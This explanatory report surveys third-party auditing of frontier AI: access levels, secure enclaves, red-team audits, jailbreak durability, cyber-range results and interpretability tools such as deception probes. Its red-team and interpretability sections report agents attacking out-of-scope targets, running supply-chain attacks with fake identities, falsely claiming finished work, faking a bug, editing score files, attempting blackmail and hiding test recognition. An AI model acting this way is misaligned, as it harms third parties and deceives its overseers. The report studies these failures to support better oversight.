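The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models gave a different answer under pressure from the one they gave in neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, and more access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor of a frontier model would be looking for lies that nobody had asked for, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than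 0.99 to how well the probes would do in an audit.

#### How far the results apply

None of these experiments used a frontier model, and the classifiers in two of them were tiny. The scores are also lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might score higher. "Computing power" here refers only to the size of the probe. In an audit of a frontier model, running the model and searching for attacks would probably take far more computing power than the probe.

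Regulators can still use these results when negotiating access. If a developer refuses access to activations, a regulator that wants to measure bias can ask for more queries instead, but one that wants to know whether the developer's answers are genuine should not accept that substitute.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Goyal and colleagues measured how well an auditor could answer one question at a time, whereas the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues apply to a whole audit. Auditors have to take less on trust at higher levels. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

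| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; safety records and logs; staff interviews | That the parts they sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
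| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of all models; training data; internal communications about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus computing hardware and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption |

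At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but would miss a model the company had not disclosed. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the release rules. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, though not a sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

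The scale links greater confidence to deeper access. This need not conflict with the fairness results, because much of the extra access at the higher levels is meant to rule out deception by the company, and access made the most difference in the manipulation experiment.

AAL-3 is not yet feasible, partly because auditors would have to rule out any large training run the developer had hidden from them. That would require accounting for the work of perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, which is technically difficult. The developer would also need a safe way to give outsiders access to all its models for years, and someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors.

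Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations in which a well-funded company or state may be trying to cheat, such as a US-China agreement on AI safety. Auditors would need chips that produce proof of what they have run and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They would also take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues suggested that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

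Auditors can get less access than AAL-1 provides, even after a serious incident. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

### Trade secrets, theft and privacy

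Developers have good reasons to be careful about access, since the weights cost an enormous amount to produce. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that stays open after an evaluation ends. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

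Most of their examples do not involve evaluators. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak shows the risk of handing over copies, but it is weak evidence about the risk of letting auditors examine weights that stay on the developer's servers.

Black-box access can also reveal secrets. A competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, as OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done. Researchers can use a commercial model's output probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a developer's secrets. A small subset of the weights would be of little use to a thief, while the results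 of some calculations combining weights with activations might allow someone to reconstruct the model. They want a procedure for settling disputes over requests, since a developer may object to a request that looks harmless to the auditor.

Privacy law also limits access to some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information. Another objection is that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. Hurel and colleagues describe a case consistent with this reply, in which US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres.

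Auditors also have secrets to protect, especially their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current arrangements are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' secrets.

### Secure rooms and enclaves

One solution is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let auditors send instructions for what to run there. An auditor could request the activations on 1,000 prompts or train the model further, but couldn't copy it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. They also describe a variant in which auditors write their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real one. Nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and fully secure. The developer may also be able to see the tests.

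Auditors can work more freely in a secure room at the developer's offices, using monitored computers. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's confidential information. Developers would have to staff the room, and auditors would have to travel to it. Because the developer controls the building and the computers, it could also watch or influence the tests. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent this.

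A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory. The developer can load its model and the auditor can load its questions without either seeing the other's data. The enclave then produces a certificate showing that it ran only the code both had approved.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Anthropic could read the test code but not the biology questions, and the test took less than two hours after setup. However, the trial involved no confidential material, because the questions were public and the model was GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download.

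A more realistic trial followed in November 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that a group including Google, OpenMined and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, with private questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The group ran the test in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. It believes this was the first such test to keep both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's questions secret.

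The trial shows that enclaves can work with more than toy models, but Flash Lite is one of Google's lighter models. The method will probably be harder to apply to the largest models because they run on many chips at once. The trial also used the enclave to protect a question-and-answer test, so auditors would still need to show that an enclave can support a long search through a model's internals.

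### Checking that customers get the audited model

A developer could load one model into an enclave and serve another to its customers. This can also happen unintentionally, because developers often keep changing a model until release. Charnock and colleagues warn that after a 20-day evaluation, the tested version may differ too much from the released one. Giving evaluators more time can therefore make this problem worse.

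For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop a "statistical signature" of the model. An auditor could, for example, send the same prompts many times to the audited model and the public product, and compare how often each gives certain answers. A consistent difference suggests that the weights or settings have changed, while a single different answer means little because a model's answers vary between attempts.

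This check needs little more than ordinary access to the product, but its results can mislead. Two models might agree on 5,000 prompts and still differ on a dangerous subject that none of the prompts covered. Answers can also differ when the audited model hasn't changed, because the company has changed its standing instructions or sends some requests to a smaller model. A dishonest developer could recognise the auditor's queries and send only those to the audited version, so it would be sensible to make some queries from ordinary customer accounts.

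AAL-4 would rely on hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what it is running. An auditor could take a digital fingerprint of the weights during the audit and compare it with a signed record from the chips that serve customers. Changing even one weight would produce a different fingerprint. This works only for chips the auditor knows about, so a company could run another version on undeclared hardware. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose having auditors account for the company's computing power and paying whistleblowers who report undeclared hardware.

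## Red-team audits

Once auditors have access to the right model, a red team can attack it and record how far the attack got and what resources it took. Some red-team audits test whether the safeguards hold against a determined user. Others switch the safeguards off to find out what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. A newer kind gives the model a task in a simulated setting and checks whether it does something harmful that nobody requested. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it might refuse every dangerous request but still break into a stranger's computer while working alone on a legitimate job.

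### Planning the attack

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they could already do without the AI and how it would help them. OpenAI described two threats for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. It said that malicious people might use the model to attack well-defended computer systems, and that the model might take unauthorised action itself. Testers use the threat model to decide what to look for. If they are worried about a student with no laboratory training, they need to know whether such a student could follow the AI's advice. Basic advice would hardly matter to a state's hacking unit, so testers worried about one should look for attacks it couldn't have managed alone.

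Testers need a mix of skills. A chemist may not know how to get past a filter, and someone who does may not be able to tell whether the resulting recipe works. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a team with expertise in computer security and AI agents found two new flaws in the product. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, an attack that makes the AI follow someone else's instructions.

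The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. A conventional security tester might well have dismissed the two flaws. This account comes from OpenAI, which presents the partnership as a success but had little reason to exaggerate a vulnerability in its own product.

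Testers also need a budget, usually measured in hours or days for people and in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for AI agents. A small budget or poor tools can hide a dangerous ability. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes an experiment in which researchers spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one model. Its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. An attacker might put in the same two weeks, so an auditor who tests the model with basic tools will probably underestimate the danger.

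Because a model's answers vary, testers repeat each attempt, and UK AISI usually does so ten times. Testers also agree on which targets are off limits. An AI agent that carries out attacks needs clear limits too, and UK AISI found in 2026 that it is easy to leave a gap in them.

### From a successful attack to a repair

Testers should define success before they begin. In its safeguard tests, UK AISI looks for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a range of forbidden requests. The answers it produces must also be nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards, so a model that agrees to help but gives a muddled answer doesn't count as broken.

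In a long simulated cyberattack, testers can count completed steps as well as full successes, since a model that regularly gets two-thirds of the way is more worrying than one that fails at the start. They also need to read what the model did, because a tester who checks only the final answer may credit a model with a skill when it has only found a way around the test. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

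The testers then grade each finding by severity. A finding is serious if it could do great damage, works reliably and needs little skill to repeat. Testers can easily grade too low if they look at each weakness separately. For example, either of the flaws that CAISI combined in ChatGPT Agent would have seemed minor on its own.

Testers normally report what they find to the developer in private, because publishing a working attack would give it to everyone. Ordinary software security has long had rules that give the company time to release a fix before the finder goes public. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have studied how far those rules suit AI. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the auditor's findings but not influence the conclusions. They also want legal protection for testers who act in good faith.

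A jailbreak is often harder to fix than a software bug. A programmer can usually correct the faulty code, but a developer that blocks one successful prompt may leave many similar prompts that still work. Testers should therefore retest with variations of the attack as well as the original. They should also check that the product still answers legitimate questions, because a developer can stop almost any attack by making the model refuse nearly everything.

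### How long safeguards hold

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. All of them would have failed a pass-or-fail test, but AISI also measured how much work each attack took, which varied widely between systems.

UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. UK AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer to develop a similar attack.

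Two systems are too few to show a trend, and biology is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. When UK AISI attacked the same model with other kinds of forbidden request, it broke the safeguards much faster. Basic attacks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems from other developers, and open-weight models' safeguards were broken very quickly. Some systems even answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences. A regulator that tested only a leading company's biology safeguards would overestimate the industry's safeguards, and perhaps even that company's safeguards as a whole.

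More capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI held a public competition, supported by UK AISI, in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attacks succeeded. That is only about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. UK AISI used data from the competition to compare each model's resistance to attack with its score on a test of scientific knowledge. Differences in the test scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

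Attack and defence have both advanced since then. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, seven hours of expert work may no longer be much of an obstacle. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at resisting hostile instructions hidden in material it reads. OpenAI measured this itself, and the claim covers only one kind of attack.

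### What a model can do with the safeguards off

UK AISI measures a model's hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model has to break into them without human help, and its safeguards against cyber misuse are switched off.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps. The Decoder reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving when the tokens ran out, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have done better.

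A month later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to solve the Cooling Tower range. These networks were small and undefended, and AISI gave the models access to them from the start. The results therefore show that a model could take over a weak network once inside it.

In December, UK AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which it built with SpecterOps, an American security company. The NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with modern security controls. UK AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find in its earlier ranges, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had none. The models had to work out for themselves how to take administrative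 control of the research part of the network.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
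| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one run cut short by a technical fault |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building a cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

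The test doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside, because a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the researchers as saying that the models in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise". The error can't fully explain their success, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and never succeeded.

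The network had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders. A good team might notice one at some point in 15 hours. UK AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

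In other ways the test may have understated the danger. UK AISI thinks that the models can probably do more than it has reported, and that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve their results.

Irregular, a private evaluator, also tested GPT-6 Astra, with challenges that use real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none of the hardest. A regulator that saw only the model's perfect score on Zero Energy might think it could break into any system.

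CAISI also takes part in this kind of testing. In July 2026, it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Testing without safeguards is especially relevant to open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

### What a model does without being asked

During a routine cyber test in the summer of 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing attacked real people and organisations. UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. OpenAI reports that one of the models, its GPT-5.6 Sol, took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

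The instructions had named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. UK AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. But as OpenAI explains in its account of the incident, nobody had told the agents explicitly what they could do on the internet, and UK AISI regards this as a possible cause. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but less realistic, since real attackers can look things up.

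UK AISI then built a test to study the behaviour safely. It gave OpenAI's models difficult cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by chance. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the internet was simulated. Another AI model made up the response to every tool call, so the tested model could not reach any real network.

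The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the models for one, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, and when security reviewers correctly objected to its code, it used fake accounts to argue against them.

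Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports these figures. The 29.2% rate comes from runs before UK AISI changed the instructions to limit the task explicitly to certain named local systems, though the headline could suggest that Astra ignored an explicit ban in those runs. After the change, Astra still completed such attacks, but only occasionally.

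Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A firm "no" might have stopped some of the attacks, so the 29.2% depends partly on the reply the researchers chose for the simulated supervisor.

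UK AISI chose tempting situations and switched off the filters meant to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% attack rate should also not be expected in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative because all three took the same test, but it could mislead if one of them recognised the simulation more often than the others. UK AISI considers this kind of awareness the main limitation of its results.

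In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic web-browsing and office tasks. Both findings may be right, since a model can become more careful in office tasks and more aggressive when it is stuck on a hacking problem. An auditor who relied on either test alone could rank the two models wrongly for the other setting.

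UK AISI knew what to look for partly because of earlier incidents. It says that finding kinds of failure no previous model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

### Attacks compared with a question bank

China takes a more standardised approach. Its 2024 technical standard for generative AI services, TC260-003, requires a provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from politically forbidden content to discrimination. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also draw at least 300 questions that the service should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. To catch excessive caution, they ask at least 300 harmless questions, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of them. Providers can carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone else. The document became the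 basis for a national standard in 2025.

Such a test is cheap and easy to repeat, and inspectors without specialist skills can run it. It covers many subjects, while a red team may spend a week on one. The harmless questions also measure whether the safeguards have made the product useless, which attackers usually ignore.

But a service could pass while giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and answering 15 of 300 questions it should refuse. Those failure rates may be tolerable for rude remarks, but not for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic. The questions also stay the same whatever the service answers, whereas an attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. Providers also know the questions in advance because they write them.

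Question banks are better than red teams at measuring what a model knows. UK AISI uses two private sets, each with more than 280 open-ended questions, to compare models with experts in biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models now score much higher. With the safeguards off, testers have no refusals to get past, so they can measure knowledge with plain questions. Testing the safeguards themselves requires someone who adapts to the model's responses. A regulator could sensibly use a question bank to find weak areas and then have a red team attack them.

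### What successes and failures prove

One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail under the test's conditions, but not that a typical criminal could repeat the attack or that the answers would enable anyone to cause harm. UK AISI warns that its safeguard tests measure whether a model complies, and that compliance may not reflect the risk if the information is wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

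An auditor learns less from a red team's failure than from its success, because the safeguards may be strong or the testers may have lacked time, skill or the right tools. A failure can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 an auditor could have truthfully reported that no model had solved Cooling Tower, but by May a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had done so. A later section covers the statistics of how much confidence an auditor can draw from a given number of failed attempts.

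For safeguards, "hours to first success" is a more useful measure than pass or fail. It shows whether a developer's defences are improving even when testers eventually break all of them. It also makes failed attacks informative. If two experts find nothing in 40 hours, a successful attack would take those experts at least that long under those conditions. The measure also suits what safeguards can realistically achieve, since AISI argues that they can delay misuse while defenders prepare but will not prevent all of it.

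But the number of hours means little unless the regulator also knows how skilled the testers were, what access and tools they had, which requests they tried and what they counted as a success. If one expert takes seven hours, another might take two or twenty, so it would be better to have several people attack independently. Machine time should be reported separately, because an automated attacker can run continuously and make many attempts at once.

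The hours needed to find an attack apply only to the first person who finds it. UK AISI's expert broke the weaker of the two systems in 10 minutes because someone else had already found and published the flaw. If the seven-hour attack on the other system leaked and the developer didn't fix the flaw, the next attacker might need only minutes.

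## How interpretability tools are used in an audit

A red team can only record what a model does while someone is attacking it. If the model behaves well, the testers may not know whether it always would or only did so because it detected signs of a test. Auditors with white-box access can look for the difference in the model's activations, but nobody has labelled what those activations represent.

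For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. A concept such as "danger" usually corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers, which researchers think of as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Interpretability tools find these directions, measure how strongly they are present, or change them.

### What each tool computes

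A linear probe answers a question chosen beforehand, such as whether a statement is a lie. It takes the activations at one layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

flag the text if score > t

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and t is the threshold. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and b is zero. The score is then 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the auditor would flag the text if t were 0.5 but not if it were 1. The weights come from training on labelled examples. Probes take very little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations, but a probe can only find what someone trained it to find.

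A sparse autoencoder is more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero for any one token. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that are not zero:

f = max(0, E·a + c)

a ≈ D·f + d

Here a is the list of activations and f is the list of features. Training sets the values in E, D, c and d so that the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, with a penalty for using many features at once. Because of the penalty, a feature often represents one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most and then name it, so the names are informed guesses. The auditor gets a list of named features for any passage that looks suspicious. The rebuilt activations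 also never exactly match the originals, and the missing part could contain what the auditor is looking for.

Probes and autoencoders can show that a model represents something, but not that this affects what the model does. Steering tests the effect directly. The tester adds a direction v to the activations while the model is running, at a chosen strength s:

new activations = a + s·v

The direction might be the difference between the model's average activations on honest answers and on dishonest ones. A positive s strengthens the concept and a negative s weakens it. The auditor can also remove the concept altogether. The auditor compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. A large enough change in any direction will garble the model's answers, so a careful auditor also tries a random direction of the same size.

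Other tools put activations into words. The newest is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in the activations at each layer would alter the words the model goes on to produce. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts, which gave them one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a set of activations, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, W, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

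token scores = softmax(W · norm(J · a))

"Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns them into proportions that add up to 1. The auditor reads the highest-ranked words, which are those the activations would tend to make the model output at some point, though not necessarily now. In one example, a user wrote that all their pain was gone after taking Tylenol. At 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still processing the user's sentence, and at 1,000 mg it gave "safe".

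Anthropic also uses natural language autoencoders, which produce a written description of the activations instead of a list of words. These descriptions are easier to read, but readers may also be more likely to believe them when they're wrong.

### A deception probe from labels to false alarms

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect a common kind of dishonesty, in which an AI agent tells its user it did something it didn't do. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and put them under pressure, for example by limiting how often they could query a service. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to clear out a mailbox. It used up its queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

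The labels came from another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It judged every run three times. An agent that admitted it had failed did not count as deceptive.

The researchers then fed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and saved its activations at layer 27 for the text the agents had written. They trained the probe to give high scores to false claims and low scores to other text. A run's score was the highest score of any token in it.

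Finally, they set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate by choosing the score that only 1% of honest turns exceeded. A turn is one step of the agent's work. They tested the probe on 37 Gemini runs that contained a false claim and 295 that did not.

| Honest turns wrongly flagged | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

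The probe had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.979, but at the strictest setting it missed four out of five false claims. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable, so an auditor needs to see the detection rate at the threshold that will be used in practice.

The false-alarm rate is also less strict than it looks, because it is measured per turn, while the detection rate is measured per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. A false-alarm rate of 1% per turn could therefore mean that the probe flags anywhere from about 1% of honest runs, if the false alarms are concentrated in a few runs, to about 16%, if each falls in a different run.

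Deception can also be rare, which makes false alarms matter more. The judge found it in 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's runs. In 1,000 runs at that rate, the probe at the 2% setting would catch about 10 of the 17 deceptive runs and wrongly flag at least 20 honest ones. Someone would have to read all the flagged runs, which is manageable and much quicker than reading all 1,000, but at least two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

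The probe also read GLM's activations, not those of the Gemini model that had made the false claims. An auditor can therefore use the method on a closed model with only the transcripts. But the probe detected how GLM represents Gemini's false report, so it provides no evidence about what was going on inside Gemini. It would probably also miss a lie that left no trace in the text.

Small choices in setting the threshold can greatly change the result. In 2025, the developers of a deception probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

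### Anthropic's analyses of its own models

Most of the published interpretability work on leading commercial models comes from Anthropic, which examines its own models and reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each release. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic used probes and a tool that puts activations into words on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote that it recognised one in 0.8%. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 away from recognising tests, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

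Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to several more cases from Anthropic's audits. In a test before Opus 4.6 was released, the model couldn't find a bug in an operating system's code, so it decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens returned "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens returned "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values.

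An auditor could have caught both deceptions by checking the files, without a lens. The lens adds evidence about whether the model misread its instructions or cheated deliberately, and those problems need different fixes.

In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, the lens helped explain behaviour that the transcript left unexplained. An automated tester gave the model made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. It might have been covering up bad news about its maker, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, so it had more likely taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. That would explain why the model left the results out, but it was still wrong to invent progress.

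The word "fake" came up in both the bug case and the search case, but it referred to the model's own fabrication in one and to somebody else's in the other. In a third test it referred to the test itself. The lens shows words without their context, so the auditor has to work out from the transcript what each one refers to, which leaves a lot of room for them to see what they expected.

The third test also shows how alarming words can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and then learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens gave "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of this kind of scenario. When the researchers removed the directions linked to recognising a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The words pointed to a real risk,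 but an auditor who took them as a statement of intent would have been wrong about the unmodified model in every run.

The lens also misses a lot. It can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The patterns it picks up account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked those patterns, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but could no longer do more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might likewise bypass the lens.

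Anthropic did these analyses itself, so its researchers chose which transcripts to present and which positions in the text to read. Outsiders can check the method on an open model, where Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) reproduces a small example, but they can't check the findings about Claude unless Anthropic gives them the model's activations.

### UK AISI's tests and Goodfire's work at OpenAI

Cooney, Africa and Irving of UK AISI tested whether lie detectors work on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. This is a rare government study of these tools, though not an audit of a commercial product. When the models were instructed to lie, the detectors did better on more capable models. This is encouraging, because larger models could have been harder to read.

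But when the researchers trained models to hide something, the accuracy of the detectors based on activations or word probabilities fell sharply, to between 0.50 (no better than guessing) and 0.65. Auditors worry more about this kind of lie because a model with a hidden aim would have acquired that aim in training and wouldn't need to be told to conceal it.

OpenAI has hired the American company Goodfire to do some of its interpretability work. Under agreements signed in November 2026, Goodfire is placing researchers inside OpenAI to examine models during training for problems that OpenAI's usual monitoring may miss. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Goodfire calls the work "model forensics" and will have access to internal signals from the training process. Goodfire built an early version of its platform, Ember, on sparse autoencoders and offered it for open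 models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

Auditors can usefully apply interpretability tools during training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive decisions, and it learned of the problem from users' complaints. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that OpenAI's tests had given it little information about what it was changing inside the model. A tool that compared checkpoints before and after the update might have revealed the change earlier. However, Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such tools, and a test that simply asked the model for its opinion of bad ideas might also have caught the flattery.

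OpenAI's announcement says that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve its models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement is indeed closer to debugging than to an audit, because Goodfire has no outside standard to test OpenAI against and no announced duty to reach a verdict.

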